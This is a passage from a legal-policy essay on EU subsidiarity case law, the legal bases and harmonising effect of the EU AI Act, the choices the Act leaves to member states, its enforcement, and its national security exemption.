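Poland and Romania were the only countries that objected more often than the median and also brought at least two of the nine cases. France, Germany and Sweden also objected often, but at least twice they went to court to defend an EU law that another party was challenging. Huysmans and colleagues think that governments avoid suing mainly because they are unlikely to win and would lose goodwill in Brussels.

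Subsidiarity challenges are unlikely to succeed because of how the Court reasons, as *Vodafone* (2010), one of its more searching reviews, shows. The Union had capped both wholesale and retail charges for using a mobile phone abroad. When a German customer makes a call in France, the French network charges the German operator a wholesale price, and the German operator charges its customer a retail price. A French regulator has little reason to hold the wholesale price down, because the savings go to Germans. This spillover is a fairly clear case for Union action, but a German operator's bill to a German customer looks like a matter for Germany. The Court held that the two prices were inextricably linked, so the Union could regulate both, and the regulation as a whole respected subsidiarity.

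So an EU law that addresses a cross-border problem can also cover a domestic one. The Court applied the same reasoning when Estonia challenged a directive on company accounts. The directive was meant to make accounts comparable across Europe and to spare small firms unreasonable paperwork, and Estonia argued that it could look after its small firms better itself. The Court replied that the two aims belonged together and that subsidiarity applies to a law as a whole, not to each provision. It gave no weight to Estonia's unusually advanced system of electronic reporting, though Pius XI would presumably have counted Estonia as a capable smaller body.

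This reasoning would support broad EU rules on AI. Software that sorts job applications crosses borders, so common rules for testing it are easy to defend. The same law could then also regulate how a Munich employer treats its applicants.

In most other cases the Court has looked only at whether the legislators considered subsidiarity. It restated its test in *Philip Morris*, a 2016 tobacco case. Under that test, the Court decides whether the Union's legislators were entitled to conclude, from a detailed statement, that the Union could achieve the aim better, without deciding whether they were right.

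Judgments since 2020 have not changed the pattern much. The European Commission's *Annual Report 2024 on the application of the principles of subsidiarity* (2025) describes a case in which the General Court, the lower of the two EU courts, again found no breach of subsidiarity. In another case, the same court held that Protocol No 2 gives national parliaments a say on subsidiarity but not on proportionality, which narrows the proper scope of a reasoned opinion.

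In August 2024 the French National Assembly became the first national chamber to bring a subsidiarity action under the protocol, against a new asylum and migration law. French rules allow 60 of the Assembly's 577 deputies to start such a case, so an opposition group can bring a subsidiarity challenge, which governments have mostly declined to do. The case was still open when the Commission reported in September 2025.

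### Davies's objection

Gareth Davies, a scholar of EU law, blames this weak enforcement on the principle itself rather than on timid judges. In *Subsidiarity: The Wrong Idea, in the Wrong Place, at the Wrong Time* (2006), he argued that a court applying subsidiarity takes the Union's aim as given and considers only which level of government can best achieve it. But disputes over power are usually about whether the aim justifies a country losing its own way of doing things. A country may think it does not, even while accepting that the Union would achieve the aim better, and subsidiarity does not address that objection. Davies preferred a fuller version of proportionality, in which a court would weigh the importance of the Union's aim against the loss of national autonomy.

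In the two-region example from the previous section, a uniform rule could raise total welfare slightly and still leave region 2 much worse off. A legislator who asks only whether the centre can protect people better does not have to consider that loss.

The way the Union words its aims makes the problem worse. If a law's stated aim is to have the same rules everywhere, no member state can achieve it alone, so stating that aim is enough to pass the subsidiarity test.

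The treaty itself offers a partial answer to Davies. Under the subsidiarity test in Article 5(3), the EU may act only if member states cannot "sufficiently" achieve an aim, and sufficient is less than complete. A court could read that word as allowing an aim to go partly unmet for the sake of local choice. But it would then have to decide how much of a common aim is enough, and the judges show no sign of wanting to do that.

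### Politics before adoption, evidence in court

A more practical defence of subsidiarity is that it constrains legislation before it passes. On this view, the shortage of successful court challenges is little evidence that the principle is ineffective, because the worst proposals never become law and governments negotiate away the worst parts of the others.

Huysmans and colleagues found some support for this. They could trace six of their nine cases through every stage, and in those six, member states sought annulment 13 times (counting each state separately in each case). In 10 of the 13, the state had voted against the law in the Council. Eleven parliaments had objected to the rules on posted workers, but only Poland and Hungary voted against them, and only those two sued. Perhaps the other nine governments got what they wanted in the negotiations.

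They may also have given up, or disagreed with their own parliaments from the start. The counts don't show which explanation is right, and there are only six cases. Huysmans and colleagues cite earlier research in which the Commission did seem to change or drop proposals after objections. In 2025, the European Parliament saw little evidence that reasoned opinions lead the Commission to change its proposals significantly. Both findings could be true if the Commission responds to political opposition in general and a subsidiarity objection is only one sign of that opposition.

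Use of the system has also fallen. The European Commission received 84 reasoned opinions in 2013 and 14 in 2024, six of which came from Sweden's parliament.

Critics who want the courts to do more have mostly asked for stricter procedural review. Judges would make legislators show the evidence on which they decided, rather than decide for themselves which level of government does a job better. The Court did this for proportionality in October 2024, when several member states challenged the Union's road-haulage laws. One provision required lorries in international transport to return to base every eight weeks. Legislators had added it during negotiations and could not show the Court the basic facts behind it, so the Court annulled it without deciding whether it was proportionate.

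That reasoning does not seem limited to lorries or to proportionality, and it avoids the complaint that judges lack the expertise to compare levels of government. Advocate General Kokott, one of the Court's advisers, had already discussed in a tobacco case how legislators should justify Union action. The European Parliament now wants the Commission to support its proposals with figures and a comparison between member states. A 2021 Parliament working paper went further and suggested a separate subsidiarity chamber made up of the presidents of national constitutional courts.

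Procedural review would not satisfy Davies, because legislators could thoroughly document that the Union is better placed to achieve an aim that the Union itself chose. It would help with a different problem, which is that nobody currently has to produce much evidence that member states cannot achieve the aim themselves.

### The AI Act proposal of 2021

When the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it argued in the explanatory memorandum that member states could not achieve the proposal's aims alone, because AI often relies on large and varied datasets and can be part of any product that moves freely within the internal market. It said that diverging national laws would create legal uncertainty, obstruct trade and protect people unevenly, and that only common action could protect the Union's digital sovereignty and let it shape global rules.

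The argument about products works well for the duties on developers, since the Toronto firm can sell the same program in Munich and Lisbon. It is weaker for the duties on the Munich employer, who hires in one place. The divergence in national laws was mostly a forecast, since no member state had a general law on AI at the time. Under the procedural review the Court applied in the lorries case, the Commission might have had to show which national rules were coming and what they would have cost.

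Davies's pattern is easy to find here too. In a letter to the Dutch Senate, the European Commission (2022) listed the proposal's specific aims. These included safe systems that respect fundamental rights, which a member state could at least attempt by itself, and a single market for trustworthy AI, which no member state could create alone.

No national parliament formally objected that the AI Act breached subsidiarity, although all of them could have. The European Commission's *Annual Report 2021 on the application of the principles of subsidiarity* (2022) breaks down all 16 reasoned opinions from that year. Nine concerned a package of climate laws, and the others concerned health, migration, minimum wages and value added tax. The AI Act received none of the 18 votes required for a yellow card.

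*COM(2021)0206*, a page in the European Parliament's database, lists contributions on the proposal from seven national parliamentary chambers. Germany's upper chamber, the Bundesrat, in *Vorschlag für eine Verordnung des Europäischen Parlaments und des Rates* (2021), welcomed the proposal as the world's first legal framework for AI. The Czech Senate, in its *254th Resolution of the Senate* (2021), agreed with its government's position and warned about scoring people by their social behaviour or credit. A committee of the French Senate adopted its *Political opinion on the Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament* (2023) almost two years after the proposal. The opinion might still influence the negotiations, but the eight-week deadline had long passed, so it could not count towards a yellow card.

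The Dutch senators wrote directly to the Commission, asking about the scope of the bans, the sorting of systems by risk and the arrangements for supervision. Their questions were about what the law should contain and presupposed that the Union would write it. Two of the European Commission's answers still bear on the division of powers. In one, it pointed out that the proposal did not authorise police to identify people in public by live facial recognition. A country that wanted its police to do so would have to pass its own law, within the Union's limits, so national legislators had the final choice. This division was sensible, but it was already in the draft before any parliament replied.

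The Commission also told the senators that legislators could extend the ban on social scoring from public authorities to private companies, and the final Act covers both. Others had asked for the same change, so the Dutch Senate was at most partly responsible for it.

Defenders of the political process could read the silence on subsidiarity as a sign that parliaments looked at AI, saw products crossing borders and agreed that the Union should act. Davies could reply that parliaments were asked the wrong question under the procedure, so they took their real concerns elsewhere. The general decline in reasoned opinions explains some of the silence, but probably not all of it, because parliaments could still object when a law affected a matter they regarded as their own. Four of the 32 reasoned opinions in 2022 concerned a law on media freedom, according to the European Commission's *Annexes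 to COM(2023)640* (2023).

The silence probably reflects agreement about the Act as a whole. It is much weaker evidence of agreement about the parts that govern deployers, where the case for Union action was less strong and a chamber had little to gain by objecting to a law it otherwise liked.

In 2021, the European Committee of the Regions asked that local and regional authorities help monitor AI systems, report on how the AI Act worked in practice and contribute formally to the Commission's evaluation of it. In September 2025, by contrast, the German state of Baden-Württemberg proposed in *Entschließung des Bundesrates Die Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689 über künstliche Intelligenz* (2025) that the Bundesrat call for enforcement of the Act to rest, in principle, with the Union or the federal government rather than the states.

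That request falls under the duty to help smaller bodies with what they cannot manage, the half of subsidiarity that the Union's procedures neglect. National parliaments can use a yellow card only to ask the Union to do less. The European Parliament has suggested adding a "green card", with which a third of national parliaments could ask for a new EU law, but this would require a treaty change.

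## Legal basis and harmonisation in the EU AI Act

Subsidiarity limits how the Union uses a competence, so it applies only where the Union has one. Every EU law therefore names its legal basis, the treaty article that authorises it. The Court of Justice can annul a law that rests on the wrong article, and it has done so several times, in contrast to its record on subsidiarity.

The legal basis also affects what member states can do afterwards. Under the treaty article on culture, the Union may fund film archives and orchestras but may not harmonise national laws. Under the article on social policy, it may set minimum standards for working conditions, which member states may exceed. Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union gives the Union much more power, because it allows the Union to harmonise national laws for the sake of the internal market. A proposal normally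 passes if 55 percent of governments, representing 65 percent of the population, vote for it, so a government can be bound by a law it voted against. Article 114 has no list of subjects, which makes it the usual basis for laws on new technology.

### Two articles for one Act

Most of the AI Act rests on Article 114. The Act's recitals, which precede its articles and give the reasons for them, repeat the Commission's argument that diverging national rules could fragment the market.

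This reasoning fits the police badly, because stopping officers from scanning faces in a railway station does little for trade. The Act therefore also relies on Article 16, which lets the Union legislate on personal data, for three police uses of AI: live facial recognition and similar identification in public places, predictions that a particular person will commit a crime, and systems that sort people by biometric traits.

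Denmark and Ireland negotiated opt-outs from EU policing and justice policy long before the AI Act, and those opt-outs extend to data rules for the police. Denmark is therefore not bound by the police provisions based on Article 16, the Act's second legal basis, and neither is Ireland where it has stayed out of the police cooperation concerned. Neither country could have claimed this exemption if the whole Act had rested on Article 114.

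Under its second paragraph, Article 114 cannot be used for taxes, the free movement of persons, or the "rights and interests of employed persons". The last exclusion is awkward for the AI Act, which treats recruitment software as high-risk and requires employers to tell their workers before using a high-risk system. The likely defence is that the Act regulates a product and how customers use it, and that the benefit to workers is incidental. This defence would probably succeed, because the Court usually judges a law's legal basis by its main aim.

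### The Tobacco Advertising judgment

Liberties' *Third Party Observations to the Case C-486/24* (2026) sets out the Court's test for Article 114, with the main precedents. A law must genuinely aim to improve the conditions for the internal market. If it responds to differences between national laws, those differences must obstruct the free movement of goods, services, capital or people, and so affect the market directly.

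The leading case is *Germany v Parliament and Council* (C-376/98), usually known as *Tobacco Advertising*. In 1998 the Union adopted a directive banning nearly all tobacco advertising and sponsorship. Germany, which had voted against the directive, asked the Court to annul it, and the Court annulled it in full in October 2000. It held that the internal market article did not give the Union a general power to regulate the market, since such a power would contradict the principle of conferral. It also held that mere differences between national laws, or an abstract risk that they would obstruct trade, were not enough to justify using the article.

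The Court then considered each kind of advertising separately. Magazines cross borders, so national bans on tobacco advertisements could obstruct trade in them, and the Union could legislate about that. But a ban on advertising on posters, or on café ashtrays and parasols, did not help trade in those products. The directive also let member states impose stricter rules, and it did not guarantee that compliant products could circulate freely.

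Legislators can usually draft around this limit. In 2003 the Union adopted a narrower directive covering the press, radio, online services and cross-border sponsorship. Germany sued again and lost in 2006. *Tobacco Advertising* also allowed the Union to prevent future obstacles, as long as they were likely. This helps the AI Act, because the argument for harmonisation rested mostly on a forecast of national laws.

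The duties on the Toronto firm pass the test easily. Some of the duties on deployers look more like the ban on advertising on ashtrays. The Act requires many public bodies to assess how a high-risk system will affect people's fundamental rights before they use it, and an assessment by the city of Munich doesn't make it easier to sell software across borders. A defender could reply that rules on use affect the product. If Portugal made employers give every rejected applicant detailed reasons and Germany did not, the Toronto firm would have to build a function for Portugal that it did not need in Germany. That argument is reasonable for rules that require the software to do something, but weak for rules that only require an official to fill in a form. The Court might uphold the latter anyway, because it tends to judge a law as a whole, as it did with mobile phone charges.

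*Tobacco Advertising* limits the Union's power to legislate, but it also encourages the Union to leave member states less room when it does act. The Court objected to a law that left member states free to obstruct products that complied with it, so legislators who want a law to survive have a reason to forbid national additions.

### Hungary's challenge to the Media Freedom Act

A pending case could show how far Article 114 now reaches. The European Media Freedom Act of April 2024, which also rests on Article 114, protects journalists' sources and the independence of public broadcasters, among other things. Hungary asked the Court to annul it in July 2024, and the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-486/24* (2024) summarises the arguments. Hungary contended that the law's true aim was to promote democracy and the rule of law, that it did not regulate the economic side of the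 media, and that it belonged under culture, where the Union cannot harmonise national laws. Hungary also argued that the law did not identify the obstacles to trade it was supposed to remove and, nearly quoting *Tobacco Advertising*, that differences between national rules do not by themselves justify using Article 114.

Liberties, a network of civil liberties groups that supports the law, replied that political interference is a market problem. It said some companies had left countries where governments made business impossible for independent media, and those that stayed had to compete with state-funded rivals. On this account, media freedom is a secondary aim that also makes the market work. The Council's lawyers were more guarded. According to Agence Europe's *Legal basis of Media Freedom Act is appropriate*, they accepted Article 114 in 2023, provided the text specified how certain provisions,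 such as those on public media and media concentration, would improve the market.

The Court may never decide the question. *Recent Rulings from the CJEU and the ECtHR Impacting Audiovisual Media Services* (Cole, 2026) listed the case in May 2026 without an adviser's opinion or a judgment, and no ruling seems to have followed. Hungary also has a new government, after Péter Magyar's party defeated Viktor Orbán's in April 2026 by a margin large enough to amend the constitution (Wahl, 2026, *Hungary*). According to the International Press Institute, the new government's first media law appears to match key elements of the Media Freedom Act. A government that is adopting the rules at home has little reason to keep challenging them before the Court. If it withdraws the case, the Court will not rule on these arguments until somebody else raises them.

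A victory for Hungary would probably not endanger the AI Act as a whole, since software is much more clearly a traded product than editorial independence is. Provisions that protect rights without making trade easier, such as the one requiring Munich's assessment, would be most at risk. Member states have missed the two-month deadline for challenging the original Act directly, but a company facing a fine could still dispute its validity in a national court, which would have to refer the question to the Court of Justice before setting any of the Act aside.

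Those parts would be safe under the account in *The role of Article 114 TFEU in balancing fundamental rights* (2025), which argues that the Union has moved from facilitating a common market to building a "common regulated market", with the protection of rights as part of the design. This describes recent legislation well, but Hungary disputed whether the treaty permits it.

### Displacement of national law

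*Legal Imaginations of the AI Act*, a 2026 article in the *Common Market Law Review*, argues that the Act's main effect is probably to prevent national laws. Most discussion of the Act is instead about the duties it creates. The Act works mostly by maximum harmonisation, which means that member states may neither weaken nor strengthen the rules within its field. (American lawyers would call this preemption.) That field is very broad, because the definition of an AI system covers most software that infers from data how to produce predictions, recommendations, content or decisions, including spam filters.

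The duties are much narrower. The Act bans a few practices, regulates high-risk systems in detail, requires disclosure for systems such as chatbots and deepfakes, and has separate rules for general-purpose models. In its 2021 impact assessment, the Commission expected only 5 to 15 percent of AI applications to be high-risk. Most of the rest are "minimal-risk" systems, which have hardly any specific duties, though the Act encourages their developers to sign voluntary codes of conduct. According to *Legal Imaginations of the AI Act*, the Act therefore removes far more national regulation, actual or potential, than it replaces, which is an unusual asymmetry.

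*Legal Imaginations of the AI Act* does not treat this as a mistake. It presents preventing fragmentation as the Act's real purpose and asks only that people acknowledge this when they debate the law. Defenders of a single market can go further and argue that the deliberate choice to leave spam filters alone would achieve little if 27 parliaments could each reverse it. They can add that a large American developer could afford 27 compliance teams but a start-up in Tallinn could not, and that even a harmless-looking national rule, such as a registration form, becomes expensive when every country has a different one.

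This reply is strong for spam filters, but it depends on the centre having picked a sensible level of protection. In the two-region example, a uniform rule of 3 gave a total welfare of 9, while a uniform rule of zero gives zero, which is worse than local choice at every level of spillover in the table. People in the example valued protection quite highly, at 4 and 2, whereas EU legislators in effect assumed that its value is close to nothing for most AI systems. If they were right, displacing national rules does very little harm, but if they were wrong about some system, no country can easily correct the mistake.

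Article 7 lets the Commission add new uses to the high-risk list without a new law, but only in areas the list already covers, such as employment, education and policing. Addressing a harm in any other area would have to wait for the Parliament and the Council to amend the Act.

### May a country regulate a minimal-risk system?

Suppose a supermarket chain in Lisbon uses a program to change its shelf prices every hour, according to stock and the weather. The Act puts no particular duties on such a program. Portugal wants three rules: the developer must pass an independent test before selling the program, every shop must honour a displayed price until closing time, and the supermarket must consult its staff before installing the program.

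The first rule is probably unlawful. The Act's first recital rules out national restrictions on the development, marketing and use of AI systems unless the Act explicitly authorises them. However, a recital helps courts interpret a law but cannot create a prohibition by itself, and under Protocol No 25 a Union law displaces national law only for the elements it governs. Portugal could argue that the Act does not govern a program on which it places no duties. The Commission would answer that the Act defines the program as an AI system, sorts it into a category and provides voluntary codes for that category, so leaving it free of duties is part of how the Act regulates it. The Commission has the better argument given the Act's purpose, but the Court has not settled the point. Even if Portugal won, it would still have to justify the test under the treaty's rules on free movement.

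The second rule applies to any shop, whether a program or a manager sets its prices. The Act harmonises the law on AI, and it would be odd if a shop could escape ordinary price law by buying software. Portugal could probably keep this rule, as far as EU consumer law allows.

The third rule can stand because Article 2(11) lets member states adopt laws that give workers more protection when employers use AI, whether or not the system is high-risk. Portugal can therefore regulate a program's introduction into the workplace even when it cannot regulate the program as a product.

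Real laws are harder to sort than these three. Italy's AI law of 2025 requires lawyers, accountants and similar professionals to tell clients what AI they use. A strict reading of the first recital would seem to forbid this, since the law singles out AI and much of the software is minimal-risk. But the requirement can also be read as a rule about honesty between professionals and their clients, which has little to do with the market for software.

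Article 114 also allows exceptions, but few countries could use them here. A member state may ask the Commission for permission to keep an existing stricter law that protects certain major public interests. To introduce a new stricter law, it needs new scientific evidence about the environment or the working environment and a problem specific to that country, so hourly prices in Lisbon would not qualify.

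### What the Act leaves to member states

Apart from military, defence and national security uses, which Article 2(3) excludes altogether, the Act gives member states several choices within its field.

| Matter | Article | What a member state may decide | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 2(11) | Protect workers better by law, or allow unions and employers to agree better terms | The rule must favour workers |
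| Live facial recognition by police | 5(5) | Permit it, permit part of it, or leave it banned | Only for the purposes in Article 5, such as finding an abducted child or preventing a terrorist attack |
| Facial recognition on recorded images | 26(10) | Restrict it further | The restriction must respect other EU law |
| Regulatory sandboxes | 57 | Run one alone or share one with other countries | Each country must have access to at least one |
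| Supervisors | 70 | Choose which bodies enforce the Act | At least one must inspect the market and at least one must oversee the bodies that certify systems |
| Penalties | 99 | Set the national scale of penalties; decide whether to fine public bodies | Maximum fines for companies range up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The two most important choices let countries strengthen the Act's protections for workers and loosen its near-ban on live facial recognition. A country that does nothing keeps the common protections and the ban. Where national legislators permit live facial recognition, the police still need approval from a court or an independent authority, though in an emergency they may request it up to 24 hours after starting. Leaving this choice to individual countries suits a question on which they disagree for reasons of principle. A French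 decision to let the police scan crowds in Marseille does not expose anyone in Vienna to scanning, except when they visit.

The choice to let member states decide whether public authorities can be fined is harder to defend. If the cities of Munich and Lyon both misused the same hiring tool, one could have to pay a fine and the other might not, for reasons unrelated to the applicants or the software. The best explanation is probably that governments dislike fining themselves, and some have constitutional objections to it.

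### National authorities, the AI Office and the Digital Omnibus

Which authority enforces the Act depends on the product. The Commission oversees the American company's model, because Article 88 gives it exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It acts through its AI Office, which can demand documents, test a model itself and require a company to restrict or withdraw it. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine the company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. German authorities oversee the Toronto firm's hiring tool and the Munich employer.

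The two halves depend on each other. Suppose German inspectors suspect that the tool ranks women unfairly because of something in the underlying model. They can question the Toronto firm, but it may not know how the American company trained the model. Under Article 75, inspectors who cannot get the information may ask the AI Office, which must obtain it and pass it on within 30 days. Under this division, 27 countries do not each have to examine the same model, and officials who speak German and know German labour law supervise the Munich employer.

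The Digital Omnibus, the package behind the July 2026 amendments, shifted authority towards the EU by enlarging the AI Office's role. The Commission's original proposal of November 2025 would have made the AI Office the only supervisor of most systems whose developer also built the underlying model, and of AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Under that plan, German inspectors would have kept supervising the Toronto tool, because a different company built the model. If the American company had sold its own hiring tool, the AI Office would have supervised it. Central supervision of such a tool makes sense for the technical examination of the model, but less sense for assessing how the tool affects Bavarian applicants, because that question is just as local when one company built both the tool and the model.

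Besides postponing the duties for hiring software, the Omnibus delayed those for AI inside products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, until August 2028. It also banned systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. These changes returned little regulatory power to member states. A country that wanted to set its own tests for hiring software before the high-risk duties apply would face the same objection as Portugal, because the Union has already legislated on those tests, even though they do not bind yet. Until December 2027, then, the Act displaces national rules without yet providing the protection that was supposed to justify doing so. The main exception is for workers, because Article 2(11) lets national labour law protect them. It is unclear how far this exception covers job applicants, many of whom do not yet have an employer.

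Member states had until 2 August 2025 to appoint their authorities, and many were late. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation* lists setting up these authorities as one of the practical hurdles in many member states. It is hard to say how many of the 27 have a working authority, because a government can name one in a statute long before it hires anyone who can test software.

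The lack of a national authority weakens enforcement against products less than enforcement against employers. Under Article 79, when one country's inspectors restrict a system that breaks the rules and neither another authority nor the Commission objects within three months, every other country must act against it too. A competent authority in Germany could therefore get the Toronto firm's program off the market in a country with few or no inspectors. But the German authority could do nothing about an employer in that country who bought a lawful program and ignored the instructions. The case for a common European rule was weakest for the duties on deployers, and those duties also depend most on each country's own officials.

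## The national security exemption in the EU AI Act

The AI Act lets member states decide a few matters within its scope, such as whether their police may use live facial recognition, and leaves national security to them entirely. If a German intelligence service bought a facial recognition system for its own work, neither the Commission nor the German inspectors who enforce the Act could ask how often the system matched the wrong face.

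### What Article 2(3) excludes

The exemption has two parts, both of which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* reproduces. Under the first, the Act does not apply to areas outside Union law and does not affect member states' competences over national security, whichever body a state assigns the work to. This adds little to Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which already makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state.

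The second part exempts AI systems sold, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". It applies "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities", so it can cover a private contractor as well as an army. ECNL (2022), a European civil-society group, had complained that an early draft left unclear whether the exemption covered a company that builds a military system without a government order and then offers it to armed forces. The final wording exempts that company, provided it sells the system only for military, defence or national security purposes.

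Recital 24 gives the legislators' reasons, citing Article 4(2) for both the military and national security exclusions. For military AI, it adds that international law is a better framework for the use of lethal force. For national security, it also cites the operational needs of security work and the national rules that already govern it.

### Privacy International and La Quadrature du Net

Governments had relied on Article 4(2) before, with less success. On 6 October 2020 the Court of Justice decided several cases about phone and internet records, which show who contacted whom, when and from where. *Privacy International* concerned British rules that made telecoms companies hand these records to the intelligence agencies, while *La Quadrature du Net* and the cases joined to it concerned French and Belgian rules that made companies store them.

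The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgments in Case C-623/17, Privacy International* (2020) explains that a law requiring companies to store or hand over data falls within the EU's directive on privacy in electronic communications, even when its purpose is national security. Several governments had argued that this purpose put such laws outside the directive. An adviser to the Court, Manuel Campos Sánchez-Bordona, had recommended the same interpretation as the Court's in January 2020. According to a summary by the Court of Justice of the European Union (2020), the directive does not cover what public authorities do for security themselves, without requiring private parties to cooperate.

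The Court ruled out collecting everyone's records as a routine precaution, but states kept some powerful tools. A state facing a serious national security threat that is genuine and present or foreseeable may order companies to keep everyone's records for a limited time, and may analyse them automatically. A court or an independent body must be able to check that the threat exists. EU law therefore required governments to justify their surveillance, but did not take security policy away from them.

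### Vogiatzoglou's objection and the governments' case

The legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou argues in *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) that Article 2(3) conflicts with these judgments because it ignores the Court's distinction between what a state does itself and what it does through private companies. Vogiatzoglou considers this deliberate. Member states responded to the judgments in 2021 by proposing almost the same wording for a new electronic privacy law, and later got it into the AI Act. Vogiatzoglou treats the Court's case law as part of EU primary law, which ranks with the treaties, so it would override the Act.

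The history is persuasive, but the legal conclusion is less so. The Court of Justice of the European Union was interpreting a directive that excluded state security activities in one article and, in another, set conditions for national laws that restrict privacy to protect security. The second article would have been pointless if all such laws fell outside the directive, as the Court noted in *La Quadrature du Net*. The AI Act has no such pair of articles, and it explicitly exempts private entities.

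The Court added that Article 4(2) could not change its conclusion. Constantino and van der Linden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation*, infer that the treaty did not require the AI Act to exempt national security. That seems right, but the treaty may still permit the exemption. The Union could have left AI entirely unregulated, so it could presumably leave part of it unregulated.

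Vogiatzoglou has a stronger argument about other EU laws, which the exemption leaves in force. Vogiatzoglou argues that data protection law and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights still apply to an intelligence service's system if it uses personal data that a phone company or the police first collected. A court could also read the exemption narrowly without striking it down. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, has a similar exclusion for matters outside Union law, and the Court held in a Latvian case about drivers' penalty points that road safety does not count as national security.

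Governments can also defend the exemption on practical grounds. An intelligence service can hardly tell a product inspector which faces it is looking for, and some services already work under strict law. Constantino and van der Linden give the example of the Dutch service, the AIVD, which a 2017 statute requires to use accurate data and trustworthy algorithms and to keep people involved, much as the AI Act would if it applied.

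The Dutch example supports letting the Netherlands regulate itself here, but it is weak evidence about the other 26 countries. Constantino and van der Linden worry about states whose services have a questionable record. They imagine a tool that searches public sources and flags the wrong person, who then faces surveillance and perhaps a wrongful prosecution. That person could still invoke the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds every member state and does not exclude national security. But people rarely sue over a search they never learn about. The AI Act's duties on developers are meant to catch errors before anyone uses the system.

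The Court of Justice has not yet ruled on the exemption. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that, a year after the Act's bans took effect in February 2025, no authority had announced any action to enforce them. In July 2026 the European Union rewrote two other paragraphs of Article 2 but did not change the one containing the exemption.

### How exclusive is "exclusively"?

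The fullest official reading of the exemption so far is the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which do not bind the courts. According to the guidelines, the exemption depends on the purpose for which someone sells or uses a system, not on who they are. The sale and each later use count separately, so the same copy of a program can fall under the Act for one use and outside it for another.

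Suppose an intelligence service buys a live facial recognition system to follow foreign agents, and a year later lends it to the police, who want to find a robbery suspect in a crowd. The purchase and the first year's use are exempt. The loan brings the system within the Act, and under *Recital 24* the police, as the new user, must make sure that it complies. They would need a national law that covers that kind of crime, and the approval that the Act requires for live facial recognition. From December 2027 the system would also have to meet the high-risk requirements. The police may find this difficult, because the developer had no duty to prepare the technical documents when it sold the system. Constantino and van der Linden ask what guarantees that anyone will comply in such a case. The Act provides no good guarantee, because inspectors have to know about the loan before they can check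 it.

The service might instead keep the system and run the search itself. If the police asked for the search, the Act should still apply, because it defines law enforcement to include work that others do on behalf of the police. If the service was looking for a spy, happened to recognise the robber and passed on a tip, the search was for national security and stays exempt. An outsider would have trouble telling these two searches apart.

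A border-control tool can have two purposes from the start. If a company sells software that scores travellers for signs of both terrorism and irregular migration, it has to comply with the Act because the migration purpose is outside the exemption. An intelligence service may still use the same software to look for terrorists without following the Act's rules on use. Frontex, the EU's border agency, gets no exemption, because the guidelines place the Union's own security agencies within the Act.

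A government could try to avoid the Act's rules by calling irregular migration a threat to national security. This could matter for AI that looks for "irregular travelling patterns" in air and other traffic. Statewatch's *Cop out* reports that studies for EU institutions have considered such AI, although Statewatch knew of no police force using it. The Court's definition of national security is fairly demanding, covering activities that could seriously destabilise a country's basic structures or directly threaten its population, such as terrorism. Public security, which EU law covers, involves many of the same dangers in a more general and permanent form.

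Vogiatzoglou objects that nobody can apply this distinction when a system goes on sale, since a specific threat may later become a general one. This criticism of the definition is fair, but the word "exclusively" weakens it, because a developer who is unsure which kind of threat the buyers have in mind cannot safely say that the system serves only national security. The developer could instead build separate versions for intelligence services and for everybody else, but Vogiatzoglou doubts that this would be profitable.

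For the third example, suppose that the American model underneath the Munich hiring tool is also very good at breaking into computer networks, and a French security body tests how good it is. The tests are exempt as a national security use, but the Act still covers the model because the company sells it for all kinds of work, so the Commission continues to supervise it.

The answer is less clear if the company withholds a stronger version from the public and supplies it only to intelligence services. The second part of Article 2(3) mentions AI "systems" but not "models", while the Act's exemption for scientific research mentions both. On a literal reading, a program that the services build on the model would be exempt, but the model itself might not be. A court would probably avoid that result by relying on the first part, which protects national competence in general terms. But if the company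 also offered the stronger version to banks for finding and repairing flaws in their own software, the exemption would no longer cover the sale.

### Defence at the centre and defence with the members

Economists who study federalism usually treat defence as the clearest case for central provision, because it protects everyone in the country at once. In the United States, the federal government runs the armed forces and also regulates interstate commerce, so it can both examine an AI model as a weapon and regulate it as a product. The EU regulates AI models as products, but its member states remain responsible for national security.

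Exempting security from AI law is common. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found similar exemptions across its sample, and warned that security rules are often unpublished, which makes it impossible to tell whether they exist. The EU's exemption differs from one in a unitary state because it leaves security to 27 other governments rather than to another ministry of the same government.

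This has large spillovers, as Ohio's limit on training did. If a security body in Germany or Malta found a dangerous flaw in a model and got the developer to fix it, most of the Europeans who benefited would live elsewhere, so neither country has enough reason to look for such flaws.

The economic model leaves out some reasons for the European arrangement. Intelligence depends on secrecy, and when 27 governments share a secret, the most careless of them can expose it. National preferences also differ. Estonia, which borders Russia, could reasonably disagree with Portugal about which risks justify refusing a foreign supplier. These are good arguments for keeping informants and military operations under national control. They are weaker arguments for keeping tests of commercial models national, because any well-equipped laboratory can run those tests and they reveal much less about a country's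 agents.

### Models that are both a product and a security matter

The Union has taken on some national security work by treating it as product safety. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, those "with systemic risk", to assess and reduce the risks those models create. According to *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026), these include the risk that a model makes biological weapons easier to develop. Governments would not call that an ordinary consumer risk, but the duty rests on the Union's power to regulate the internal market, as rules for consumer products do.

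As product law, the AI Act covers only what fits its categories. The article about ESM3, a model that designs proteins, concludes that the model probably falls outside the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, despite its possible use in weapons research. A security agency would focus on the danger, whether or not the model was general-purpose. The Act also does not cover models still in research, even though a model can be stolen before its release.

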